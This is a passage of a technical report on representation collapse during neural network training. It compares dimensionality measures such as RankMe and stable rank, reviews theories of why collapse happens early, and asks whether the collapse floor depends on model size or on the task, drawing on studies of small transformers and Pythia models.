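# Whether the dimensionality floor in representation collapse depends on model size or on the task

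## What is the floor of a representation collapse, and how is it measured?

Representation collapse is a sharp fall, during the training of a neural network, in the effective number of dimensions that its internal activity occupies. At each layer, the network turns an input into a vector of hidden activations, a list of numbers called the input's representation. In a layer with 512 hidden units, representations can vary in 512 independent directions. Early in training, most of that variation often vanishes, and within a few hundred steps the representations of many different inputs can come to lie close to a flat sheet, or even a line, inside the larger space. In many cases the variation then grows back. The floor is the lowest effective dimensionality that the representations reach before any recovery.

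Researchers don't yet know what sets the floor. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on eight symbol-manipulation tasks. The floor for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock face) was near two at every model size, while the floor for multiplication rose with size. To work out what the floor depends on, we first need to know what the number measures, and the common ways of calculating it give very different results.

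### Four ways to count dimensions

Every measurement starts from an activation matrix, H, which contains the K hidden activations that each of N inputs produces at some layer. H has one row per input and one column per hidden unit, so its rows form a cloud of N points in K-dimensional space.

The singular values of H describe how far that cloud reaches in different directions. The first singular value, σ₁, comes from the direction along which the points' squared distances from the origin have the largest sum, and it equals the square root of that sum. The second, σ₂, is found the same way among the directions perpendicular to the first, and each later value among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no directions remain. A cloud that lies exactly in a plane through the origin has two singular values above zero.

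Counting the non-zero singular values gives the ordinary rank of the matrix, which is of little use here, because rounding error alone is enough to keep a singular value off zero. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, therefore used a smooth count. They wanted to judge image networks that had trained without labels, and they took over a formula that Roy and Vetterli had published in 2007:

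RankMe(H) = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Divide each singular value by their total, so that the shares sum to one. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is high when they are even and zero when a single one takes everything. Then take the exponential, which turns the entropy back into a count. (Garrido and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each share, for numerical stability.)

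Stable rank and the participation ratio use the squares of the singular values:

Stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

If H has exactly k non-zero singular values and they are all equal, all three formulas give k, the number of equally strong directions. The formulas give different values when the directions differ in strength, as they always do in real networks.

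Suppose H has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. The values sum to 19, so the shares are 10/19 and nine times 1/19; the entropy is about 1.73 and RankMe is about 5.7. The squares sum to 109, so the stable rank is 109/100, or 1.09. The participation ratio is 109² / 10,009, or about 1.19. The same cloud therefore has roughly one dimension by stable rank and participation ratio, but nearly six by RankMe. The gap arises because stable rank and participation ratio use squared singular values, and the nine small values make up 47% of the sum but only 8% of the sum of squares.

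A long tail of very small singular values widens the gap further. In the last two columns of the table below, one singular value is 10 and the rest are 0.1.

| Measure | One value of 10, nine of 1 | One of 10, 127 of 0.1 | One of 10, 199 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Exponential entropy of the squared values | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
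| RankMe | 5.7 | 30 | 64 |

Both long-tailed clouds have a stable rank close to 1, as a line would, but RankMe is 30 for one and 64 for the other. They differ only in the number of faint directions in the tail. Stable rank depends mainly on how much the single strongest direction dominates, while effective rank (which Garrido and colleagues renamed RankMe) depends mainly on how many directions carry some weight in aggregate. Gowda and Mittal (2026) therefore report both measures in *Representations Have Trajectories*.

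The measures in the table fall in the same order for every matrix, with stable rank lowest and RankMe highest, though they can tie. If RankMe is near two, like Billa's floor for modular arithmetic, the other measures can be no higher than about two. But a stable rank near one is compatible with almost any RankMe, so a RankMe floor could rise with model size while stable rank hardly changes.

The third row is listed separately because its measure is also called RankMe but is calculated differently. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activations. On the first example, this formula gives about 1.6 and the original gives 5.7, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

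Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, even if the set is curved. Points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin have two equal singular values, so the three formulas above all give 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone specifies where a point lies on the circle. Estimators usually use distances between neighbouring points, because the number of neighbours within a given radius grows faster with the radius when the dimension is higher. Doubling the radius around a point gives about twice as many neighbours on a curve and about four times as many on a surface.

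A linear count can exceed the dimension of a curved set. Garrido and colleagues passed representations of length 2,048 through a further nonlinear stage with 8,192 outputs, and in some runs the RankMe of the outputs was above 2,048. The outputs form a curved set with at most 2,048 dimensions, since 2,048 numbers determine every point in it, but the set curved through more than 2,048 linear directions. Garrido and colleagues capped the value at 2,048. The floors in the rest of this report are also linear counts, and are RankMe values computed from singular values unless the text names another measure.

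### What else moves the number

Even with the formula settled, several choices remain, and some of them can move a floor by more than the effects under study.

A matrix with N rows and K columns has at most min(N, K) singular values, so no linear measure of dimensionality can exceed the number of examples or the width of the layer, whichever is smaller. Billa used 200 examples per task. The ceiling was therefore 128 for the smallest model, set by its width, 192 for the next, and 200 for every wider model. A floor of two is far below all of these. But the ceiling also limits the length of the tail, and the last two columns of the table show the extremes of 128 and 200 singular values. A faint tail of constant strength would more than double RankMe between Billa's narrowest and widest models without any change in the dominant direction. The tails in the table are invented, and the very low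 floor for modular arithmetic shows that no such tail was present in that task. For tasks whose floors rise with model size, such a tail still needs to be ruled out as the cause.

Sample size also affects the estimate below the ceiling. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images and found that 10,000 were enough to reach more than 95% of the final value for outputs of length 2,048. They also found that the entropy-based measure needs more samples to converge than a count of singular values above a threshold. Two hundred examples would be far too few to measure a dimensionality in the high hundreds, but a sample that small is much less of a problem when the dimensionality is near two.

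The measured floor also depends on whether the activations are centred, meaning that the average activation is subtracted from every row. Singular values measure distance from the origin, so a large component shared by all the examples counts as a direction, often the strongest one. Suppose that the value of 10 in the worked example comes entirely from the average activation. Centring removes it and leaves nine values of 1, which raises stable rank from 1.09 to 9 and RankMe from 5.7 to 9. Li and colleagues assume centred activations, while Billa's formula has no centring step. Without centring, a very low floor may mean that the examples differ in very few ways, or only that their shared component is large compared with their differences.

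In Billa's data, the measured floor depends on the layer. At the low point for modular arithmetic, RankMe in the last layer was 1.7, 2.2 and 2.3 in models with 1.8, 7.4 and 25.2 million parameters. In the first layer, it was 8.2, 10.4 and 14.8. The first-layer floor therefore rises with model size, while the last-layer floor is nearly constant, with a slight upward drift. Billa's headline floors are for the last layer, whereas Gowda and Mittal mostly report the lowest value found in any layer.

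The choice of token position is easier to overlook. Language models split text into tokens and compute a hidden vector for each one, so using one row per example requires choosing which token's vector to take. Li and colleagues use the last token of each sequence, because its vector directly determines the prediction of the next token. The wrong choice can fix the result in advance. Every multiplication problem in Billa's training set starts with the same task label, and in these transformers the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. All multiplication examples therefore have identical vectors at the first position, and all three formulas give exactly 1 there, regardless of the network's size or how long it has trained.

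Some of Billa's figures must come from matrices with more than one row per example. Billa reports a RankMe of 520 for Pythia, a family of openly released language models, on a diagnostic set of 200 text passages. A matrix with 200 rows can have a RankMe of at most 200, so each passage presumably contributed the vectors of many tokens.

The measured floor depends on the probe inputs as well as the network. When Garrido and colleagues moved a trained network from the images it had trained on to other datasets, RankMe fell by around half, but a threshold-based count of dimensions stayed almost the same. They attribute this to some features occurring less often in the new images, which shrinks the corresponding singular values without reducing them to zero.

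Li and colleagues report that their trends hold across sample counts, sequence lengths, datasets and layers. This supports the shape of the curve, a fall and a later rise, but it is weaker evidence for the height of the lowest point, which is what matters when comparing floors across model sizes. The original validation of RankMe did not address model size, because Garrido and colleagues compared 110 training runs that all used the same backbone network. They also advise against using RankMe to compare runs of different training methods.

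### From collapse to acquisition

In Billa's experiments, training starts from random weights, with representations spread over many directions. RankMe drops sharply during the first 200 or so steps, for every task and in every layer. This drop is the collapse, and its lowest point is the floor. RankMe then climbs again over thousands of steps, which is the recovery. For addition, it climbs back to between 8 and 12 before the network begins to get answers right. Acquisition is the first training step from which accuracy stays above a set threshold, in Billa's case at least half of the answers correct at three or more consecutive checkpoints. The network acquires hard tasks, such as multiplication, long after the floor, but it can acquire easy ones, such as copying a string, during the collapse.

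Researchers compute RankMe only on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. In practice, the floor is therefore the lowest value among the checkpoints saved within some early window. Billa searched the first 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so only two or three checkpoints cover the entire fall. The true minimum can easily lie between two checkpoints, in which case the reported floor is too high.

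Uneven sampling makes this worse. Billa computed RankMe at 206 checkpoints for the two smallest models, 76 for the third and 126 for the next two, and notes that coarser sampling can shift the apparent time of the minimum by a few hundred steps. That is longer than the collapse itself, so coarse sampling could miss the lowest point. When values are noisy, a longer series also tends to have a lower minimum because it has more chances for a low reading. Both effects tend to lower the measured floor for densely sampled models, and here the density of sampling varied with model size.

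Not every network goes through the full sequence. Gowda and Mittal logged 4,084 runs of small networks, each with 32 training examples, and recorded stable rank at selected epochs (passes through the training data). They classed a run as collapse and recovery if its stable rank was 1.5 or less at some logged epoch and ended above 1.5, at least 0.1 higher than its minimum. Only 187 runs, or 4.58%, qualified. About 43% never went as low as 1.5, and the rest stayed low or barely rose. These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. A fall from 40 dimensions to 3 would not count as a collapse, but the cloud in the worked example would, even though its RankMe is 5.7. The 4.58% is therefore a poor guide to how often a floor in Billa's sense occurs, but it is good evidence that recovery is not automatic.

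Three other phenomena are called collapse. In deep networks built only from attention layers, the vectors of different tokens in the same input grow more alike with each layer, even when the weights are random and untrained. In neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, a classifier's representations of all examples of a class merge into a single point late in training. In self-supervised learning, where networks train without labels, some dimensions can go unused. Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022) describes an image network in which about 30 singular values had dropped to zero.

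### What could set the floor

The task may set the floor. One problem might need two dimensions and another ten, and any network trained on a problem would collapse to the number that problem requires. The floor would then be scale-invariant, meaning that it does not change systematically with the number of parameters. If model size sets the floor instead, the floor is capacity-dependent, and the same task will give systematically different values in small and large networks. Size can act through width (the length of the hidden vector), depth (the number of layers), or both.

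Training settings may also explain the pattern. The collapse happens in the first steps of training, when the learning rate is usually still rising from near zero, so the speed of that rise, the optimiser and the initial weights probably have some influence on how far the representations shrink. Finally, the pattern may be a result of the measurement, if the tail lengthens with width, the mean was not subtracted, or the checkpoints are too far apart.

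These explanations can all be true at once, and their mix may vary by task, as the contrast between modular arithmetic and multiplication suggests. They are hard to separate by comparing a small model with a large one, because the large model is wider and usually deeper, often trains at a different learning rate, and may have an activation matrix with a higher maximum dimensionality.

If the task alone fixes the floor, the practical benefit is that researchers can measure it on a small model and expect the same value in a model far too expensive to train for that purpose. Billa predicts that a model with a hundredth of the parameters should be enough to forecast how the larger model's geometry develops. It is less clear how the forecast would be used, though Billa mentions capacity planning, which means deciding how large a model a task needs. The work on the small model is quick. RankMe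 takes about a second per checkpoint on Billa's smallest model, and Billa estimates that a minimal reproduction on that model, including training, takes roughly one hour on a single graphics card.

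## Why do representations collapse early in training?

Whether the floor should depend on model size is determined by what makes the representations collapse, and theory suggests three possible causes. A network may first learn how often each answer occurs, which moves all its hidden states the same way. It may learn the strongest patterns in its data long before the weaker ones. Or its weights may line up along a few directions, which limits the variety of whatever passes through them. These mechanisms overlap, and researchers have not established which, if any, produces the floors that Billa measured.

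An explanation of early collapse has to fit two findings from *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), a version of the same study with six model sizes. Representations collapse between roughly steps 200 and 1,000 on all eight tasks at all six sizes. The collapse is also strongest near the output and weakest in the earliest layers in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa examined layer by layer.

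### Answer frequencies come first

A transformer makes its prediction by multiplying the last hidden state, h, by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields a list of probabilities, p. The loss is −ln of the probability of the correct token. Write y for the list that has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, and since the scores are Wh, the derivative with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − y). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the hidden state in the direction

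Wᵀ(y − p)

Each gradient step moves the representation towards the row of W for the correct token and away from each other row in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that row's token.

Averaged over all examples, the push is Wᵀ(ȳ − p̄), where ȳ lists how often each token is the right answer and p̄ is the average prediction. The push on any single example is this average plus a remainder that depends on its own answer and is often larger than the average. Training changes the weights, and every change moves the hidden states of many examples at once. The remainders sum to zero over the data, so they largely cancel in a network that can't yet distinguish its inputs. The average part adds up, so all the hidden states drift in the same direction.

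Billa's models have a vocabulary of 41 characters. Suppose the correct next character is always a digit, and each of the ten digits is equally common. An untrained network gives every character a probability of about 0.024, so the average push raises each digit's score in proportion to 0.076 and lowers the score of each of the other 31 characters in proportion to 0.024. The average push reaches zero once the average prediction matches the character frequencies.

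Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied this endpoint in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant is the best output a network can give while ignoring its input. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on handwritten digits from eight classes. The networks' average output came close to the optimal constant before they learned to separate the classes. Rubruck and colleagues then copied the images of each class into a separate region of a larger image, which removed all correlation between classes. The networks no longer moved towards the constant early in training. That fits the cancellation argument, because a weight change made for one class no longer carries over to the others.

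Language models go through a similar stage. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model learns to output the overall frequencies of the tokens, known as the unigram distribution, within a few hundred updates. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of four models approached this distribution early in training and later moved away from it. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) also found, in five training runs, that models learn frequent tokens earlier and produce short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text. The frequencies may well occupy a single direction in the hidden state, since *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) defines one such direction for the unigram distribution.

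A shared drift alone may not be enough to bring RankMe down to two. Suppose a layer of width 128 starts with equal variation in every direction, and training only adds the same vector to each of 200 hidden states. RankMe then reaches 2.5 only if that vector is almost 90 times as long as the typical distance of a hidden state from their average. A few hundred steps seem unlikely to produce a vector that long, so the differences between examples probably also have to shrink or concentrate in a few directions.

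Centring removes any shift that all examples share equally, so such a shift can't explain a collapse in the centred activations that Li and colleagues study. Real shifts are uneven, however. In the linear networks that Rubruck and colleagues analysed, an example moves further the more closely its input resembles the average input. These differences lie along the shared direction and survive centring. Frequency learning could therefore lower both the centred and uncentred measures, though it could lower the centred one only through these differences. Li and colleagues attribute the phases of pretraining to skewed token frequencies under this same loss, combined with a hidden width far smaller than the vocabulary.

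If this account is right, the floor should be low for every task and model size, because a constant answer needs only one direction however wide the network is. Skewed answers should deepen the collapse because they make ȳ − p̄ larger. The account also fits the pattern across layers, since the push acts directly on the last hidden state and reaches earlier layers only through the weights in between. But it doesn't explain why the floor would rise with model size in multiplication and not in modular arithmetic. Any such difference has to come from the variation that remains around the shared direction.

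An output bias, an adjustable number added to each token's score, would let the network store the unigram frequencies without moving its hidden states. Meister and colleagues set this bias to the logarithm of those frequencies before training, and their translation models learned more efficiently and performed better in the end. If frequency learning drives the collapse, initializing the bias this way should make the collapse much shallower.

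### Strong patterns come before weak ones

The second explanation comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which analyses networks that multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no nonlinearity. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its weights still follow a nonlinear path during training.

Saxe and colleagues split the correlation between inputs and targets into separate patterns, called modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength, s, which is a singular value of the correlation matrix. Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. In units where the learning rate is 1, a grows according to

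da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a appears because the gradient for each weight matrix contains the other matrix, so a mode with tiny weights receives tiny updates. Growth is at first exponential, at a rate of 2s, and it levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a small value a₀, the network has half-learned the mode after a time of about

t ≈ (1/2s) ln(s/a₀)

The strength outside the logarithm has the largest effect on learning time. With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 3 takes about 0.95 time units to learn, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 2.3. Between those times, the network has learned the stronger mode and almost nothing of the weaker one, so the function it computes is close to rank one.

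The hidden layer is less extreme than the function as a whole. The two weight matrices contribute equally to each mode, so the singular values of the hidden activations are proportional to the square roots of the mode strengths. The gap between the two modes is widest at around 1.1 time units:

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | RankMe of hidden layer | Stable rank of hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
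| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 2.13 | 0.08 | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| End of training | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.33 |

Two modes are thus enough to make the dimensionality fall and then recover. With many modes, the number of dimensions at the low point would depend on how many of the strongest modes have similar strengths. If two are equally strong and the rest are far weaker, the network learns both together and the hidden layer passes through a stage with about two dimensions. The task would therefore determine the floor. Width does not appear in the formula, so model size could affect the floor only indirectly, for instance through a₀ or the learning rate.

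This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a floor that depends on the task and not on scale, but the derivation rests on strict assumptions: uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, squared error, very small learning steps and starting weights in which the modes don't interact. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks and a nonlinear (tanh) network, starting from small random weights. The learning curves stayed close to the formula, though they caution that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. The effect also needs small starting weights, because a mode that begins near its final strength is learned with little delay.

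Frequency learning is a special case. A bias term acts like an extra input that always equals one, which strengthens the mode that links the average input to the average answer. Rubruck and colleagues prove that this constant mode is the strongest when the data meet certain symmetry conditions. The vector that weights every example equally must be an eigenvector of both the input and the output similarity matrices, and those matrices must be positive. Under these conditions, a linear network learns the constant answer first and the distinctions between inputs afterwards.

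Extending the result to realistic networks has been slow. Training starts with all weights near zero, close to a saddle, where the gradient vanishes but the loss can still fall in some directions. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks treated them as equivalent to linear ones, although experiments with nonlinear networks show repeated plateaus and drops in the loss. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

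The first escape from the saddle is better understood. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long it takes in deep networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output. The time depends on Γ, the length of the average of the inputs weighted by their targets, and on the number r of layers that start with weights of a small size ε:

- For r = 1, the time is proportional to 1/Γ.
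- For r = 2, it is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ.
- For r of 3 or more, it is proportional to 1/(Γεʳ⁻²).

With ε = 0.01, going from three small layers to four multiplies the scaling factor by 100. The total number of layers changes only the constants. Depth can thus delay the escape considerably if the added layers also start small, but this delay is not evidence about how many dimensions the network uses when it begins to learn.

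Rawal and DeWeese also found that when a target is made of several patterns, they all grow together in a fixed mixture along one direction, instead of producing several escapes. If this carried over to networks with many outputs, representations would first collapse to a single direction even for a task with many patterns, and the number of patterns would not predict the floor. But their proof covers only networks with one output, and Billa's models choose among 41 characters.

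### Weights line up

The third explanation concerns attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gives to the others, and its value matrix determines what information moves. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed how these matrices change when all their entries start out close to zero.

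Their model has one layer and outputs a single number, and the labels are +1 and −1. The weights start as random draws from a Gaussian with a very small standard deviation, ε. The loss is exponential, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. While the query and key weights are tiny, attention averages over the tokens. The largest weight-dependent term in the loss is then a product of the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices, so those three change first, while the query and key weights barely move.

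Chen and Luo prove that this simplified process almost always escapes the region of small weights in finite time. They also show that the value matrix condenses during this escape, meaning that its weight vectors align with a single direction or its opposite. The condensation result assumes that every hidden unit contributes positively to the quantity that training increases, and that the units' weights already point in broadly the same direction. The process favours input directions that resemble the label-weighted average of the inputs.

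For the second stage, Chen and Luo assume instead that the value and feed-forward matrices have almost stopped changing while the queries and keys are still small. The equations for the queries and keys then become linear, and the strongest direction in them grows exponentially faster than the rest. Once normalized by overall size, the query and key matrices tend towards rank one if a single direction is strongest, and towards rank k if k directions tie for strongest.

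In an experiment with a one-layer transformer on synthetic data, nearly all the conditions for condensation held within the first 200 steps. The rank of the query and key matrices dropped later, while the loss was on a plateau. A two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text went through the same sequence. Chen and Luo say the theory's main limitation is that it covers only two labels.

These results all concern weights, while the floor is a property of activations. If a value matrix has rank one, everything that attention adds to a hidden state lies along one direction. But most transformers add this output to the token's earlier vector through a residual connection, so the sum can remain high-dimensional. Chen and Luo's theoretical model has no residual connection. The query and key matrices affect activations less directly, because they control how tokens mix and don't supply the vectors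 themselves. Condensation is therefore a more plausible cause of an early fall in RankMe than the later stage, even though the later stage is the one called rank collapse.

Billa cites Chen and Luo to support the finding that output-facing layers collapse most, on the grounds that outer-layer parameters reorganise first. But by "outer" parameters, Chen and Luo mean the value and feed-forward matrices, as opposed to the queries and keys in the same layer. Their theory covers only one layer, and in their two-layer experiment the outer parameters of both layers condense in the initial phase. Neither the theory nor the experiment implies that collapse starts at the output and spreads backwards.

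The alignment with one direction should occur at any width, so condensation also suggests that the floor does not depend on model size. The task could affect the floor through the number of possible answers. A single direction separates two labels, and more labels would presumably allow more directions, but Chen and Luo have not shown this.

Neither Chen and Luo's theory nor Rawal and DeWeese's predicts which way the weights will move on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. No single bit correlates with the answer, so over all strings of a given length the average of the inputs weighted by their labels is exactly zero, and so is Γ. Parity is one of Billa's eight tasks, and it collapses like the others. The most likely reason is that one network learns all eight at once, so the directions learned for the other tasks also shape the hidden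 states for parity. If so, the floors that Billa reports for separate tasks are not fully independent.

### Collapse during the loss plateau

In the most direct experiments, Gopalani and Hu (2025, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*) trained small transformers on tasks where the loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. In the main task, the model sees 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, copies the first one, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model has one layer with one head of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Every training step uses 256 new sequences.

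Gopalani and Hu measured collapse by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared the hidden states at each pair of output positions in a sequence, excluding the first position, and averaged the results. The similarity was low before training, then rose quickly to about 0.95. The model began to repeat itself during the same period, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the next one. It had already learned to copy the first number. Similarity and repetition both began to fall while the loss was still almost flat.

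Collapse also appeared in multi-digit addition, running sums, permuting a sequence and counting how often each number occurs. It was milder for reversing a sequence and milder still for copying one. In running sums, the correct answer never repeats from one position to the next, yet similarity still reached 0.8, so the model can't simply have picked up repetition from its data. The same behaviour appeared on the main task with more layers, more heads, different widths, softmax attention and a different optimiser. In the deeper models, the early layers collapsed less than the last one, as in Billa's models.

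Answer frequencies are very unlikely to be the main cause here. In the main task, the 17 possible answers are almost equally common, and the vocabulary contains only one other token, a separator. So an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly is already close to the correct frequencies. The output layer's bias could absorb the small remaining difference.

Gopalani and Hu traced the collapse to attention. The vectors entering the attention layer stayed distinct, while those leaving it became nearly parallel. Multiplying the attention on the correct input positions by 10 from the start of training cut the peak similarity from about 0.95 to about 0.6 and made the peak brief. Starting the same change at step 25, 50 or 75 made the similarity drop at once. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the collapse and the plateau.

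In another test, they fixed the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the query and key weights at their values from a fully trained model, and trained the rest from scratch. Similarity reached only about 0.45, or about 0.15 when they also fixed the attention layer's value and output weights. The plateau disappeared. Fixing the feed-forward network or the embeddings without the attention weights did not help.

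These interventions changed the depth of the collapse while the task and the model size stayed the same, so the task alone does not fix the floor. The depth also depends on how soon the network attends to the right tokens. Larger models might find those tokens at a different speed, in which case size would affect the floor indirectly. Gopalani and Hu consider it an open question why training passes through such a degenerate state.

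Gopalani and Hu also looked for the effect in language models. They had Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions, then compared the last-layer hidden states behind those tokens. At every size, average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600. Many of the early outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break, and repeated tokens would tend to have similar hidden states anyway. But the results were much the same when the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repetition under greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) is not the whole explanation.

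These numbers can't be converted into RankMe floors. Take 200 hidden states of equal length in a layer of width 128, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If their remaining differences all lie along one direction, RankMe is about 1.6. If the differences spread evenly over the other 127 directions, it is about 59. Low average similarity doesn't guarantee a high RankMe either, because vectors that point in opposite directions along one line have a RankMe of 1 but can have an average similarity near zero. Gopalani and Hu also compared positions within a sequence, whereas Billa's measure is meant to capture variation across examples. A model could give all the positions in one sequence nearly the same vector and still give every sequence a different one. The Pythia results are good evidence that hidden states become nearly parallel early in training across a 200-fold range of model sizes,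 but the number of dimensions left at the low point could still differ widely between those models.

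## Does the floor stay constant in language models trained on text?

Cosine similarities in Pythia and OLMo-2 indicate that models trained on ordinary text also collapse early. Two studies measured effective dimensionality directly on these models' public checkpoints. Li and colleagues covered Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion, but they report the shape of the dimensionality curve, not its minimum. Billa compared the floors at three Pythia sizes.

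### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues fed each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text, each at most 512 tokens long, and kept the last-layer vector of the final token. From these vectors they computed RankMe (in its covariance form) and a second measure, αReQ, which describes how quickly variance falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th strongest direction, αReQ is the exponent α in

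λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if the exponent is 1, and about a thirtieth if it is 1.5.

Both measures go through the same sequence of phases in both model families. In the "warmup" phase, RankMe drops steeply while the learning rate is still rising. It then grows two- to threefold in a phase that Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". In the third phase, "compression-seeking", it falls again as variance concentrates in the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B later goes through further rounds of expansion and compression.

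The two later phases, expansion and compression, coincide with different kinds of learning. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token from the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data. In their quiz questions, 89% of these stretches were five tokens or shorter, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects memory for short phrases. Agreement peaked late in the expansion at all five sizes tested, from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Quiz accuracy rose mainly during the compression. The floor comes before both phases, when a model has learned very little about language.

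These results show that a collapse happens at every size tested, but they don't show whether every model collapses to the same depth. Li and colleagues plot RankMe during training, but they don't state the minimum for any model or compare minima across sizes. Their study therefore isn't evidence that the floor rises with width or that it stays constant.

The comparison is difficult partly because RankMe can depend on a model's width as well as on how steeply its spectrum falls. Hidden vectors have 768 entries in Pythia 160M and 2,560 in Pythia 2.8B. If variance followed the power law exactly in both models with an exponent of 1, RankMe in its covariance form would be about 152 in the smaller model and 323 in the larger one. With an exponent of 1.5, it would be about 18 and 20. Extra width can thus double RankMe when the spectrum is flat but barely change it when the spectrum is steep. The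 spectrum is likely to be steep near the floor, so two models of very different width could have similar floors because their leading directions dominate to the same degree. αReQ has no built-in dependence on width, so its extreme value at the low point is useful to consider alongside the RankMe floor.

A low RankMe also doesn't mean that the faint directions are useless. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia 1B, accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, slightly below chance. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. The other Pythia and OLMo-2 models behaved similarly. These figures describe trained models, and early in training the faint directions may hold only randomness left over from the initial weights. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the floor as a measure of how much information the network holds.

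### The proposed cause explains the later phases better than the floor

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a small linear model trained on cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Let F be the matrix of representations, with one row per example, and W the output matrix, with one row per token. Let A hold the errors, meaning the predicted probability of each token minus 1 if it is the correct token and minus 0 otherwise. Gradient descent then changes the two matrices according to

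dF/dt = −ηAW and dW/dt = −ηAᵀF

where η is the learning rate. If the two matrices start out balanced (FᵀF = WᵀW), they keep the same singular values, and each singular value sᵢ follows

dsᵢ/dt = ηgᵢsᵢ

The factor gᵢ measures how well a change along direction i would reduce the current errors. Directions that are already strong grow faster in absolute terms, so the network tends to put new information into them. But the dimensionality, as measured by RankMe, changes only when gᵢ differs between directions, because equal values would make all the singular values grow by the same factor.

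Unequal token frequencies provide such a preference. In the small model, the representations of frequent tokens separate first, and the leading directions of F and W line up. The representation space then expands as predictions for the frequent tokens become more confident. Rare tokens separate last. If the network has too few dimensions to give them their own, it reuses the dominant ones, which lowers RankMe again.

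Li and colleagues tested whether the late compression requires some tokens to be more common than others and the representation to have too few dimensions for the vocabulary. The compression disappeared when they made all tokens equally common. It also disappeared when they used three dimensions for four tokens. Three dimensions are enough in that case because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and four scores have just three independent differences. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the compression, but the warmup phase remained in all three controls. Both conditions are therefore necessary for the late compression in this model, but the experiments give no reason to think they determine the floor.

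The small model also omits a likely cause of the early collapse. Its inputs are all orthogonal, so learning one example never changes the representation of another, and the cancellation that would leave a common drift can't happen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and that the work still has to be extended to full transformers.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine how many dimensions a network uses; the training objective can also change it. In an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished pretraining, Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose during training on example answers and then on human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These changes happen long after the floor, though.

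### Billa's floors at three sizes

Billa measured RankMe separately on seven sets of prompts, each meant to draw on a different ability. The table lists them from highest to lowest RankMe in the two smaller models.

| Prompt set | What the prompts contain | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | Passages held out from Pythia's training corpus | 200 |
| Logical | Simple deductions from stated premises | 26 |
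| Semantic | Word analogies | 30 |
| Factual | Facts to complete, such as the capital of a country | 51 |
| Syntactic | Sentences that test subject-verb agreement | 36 |
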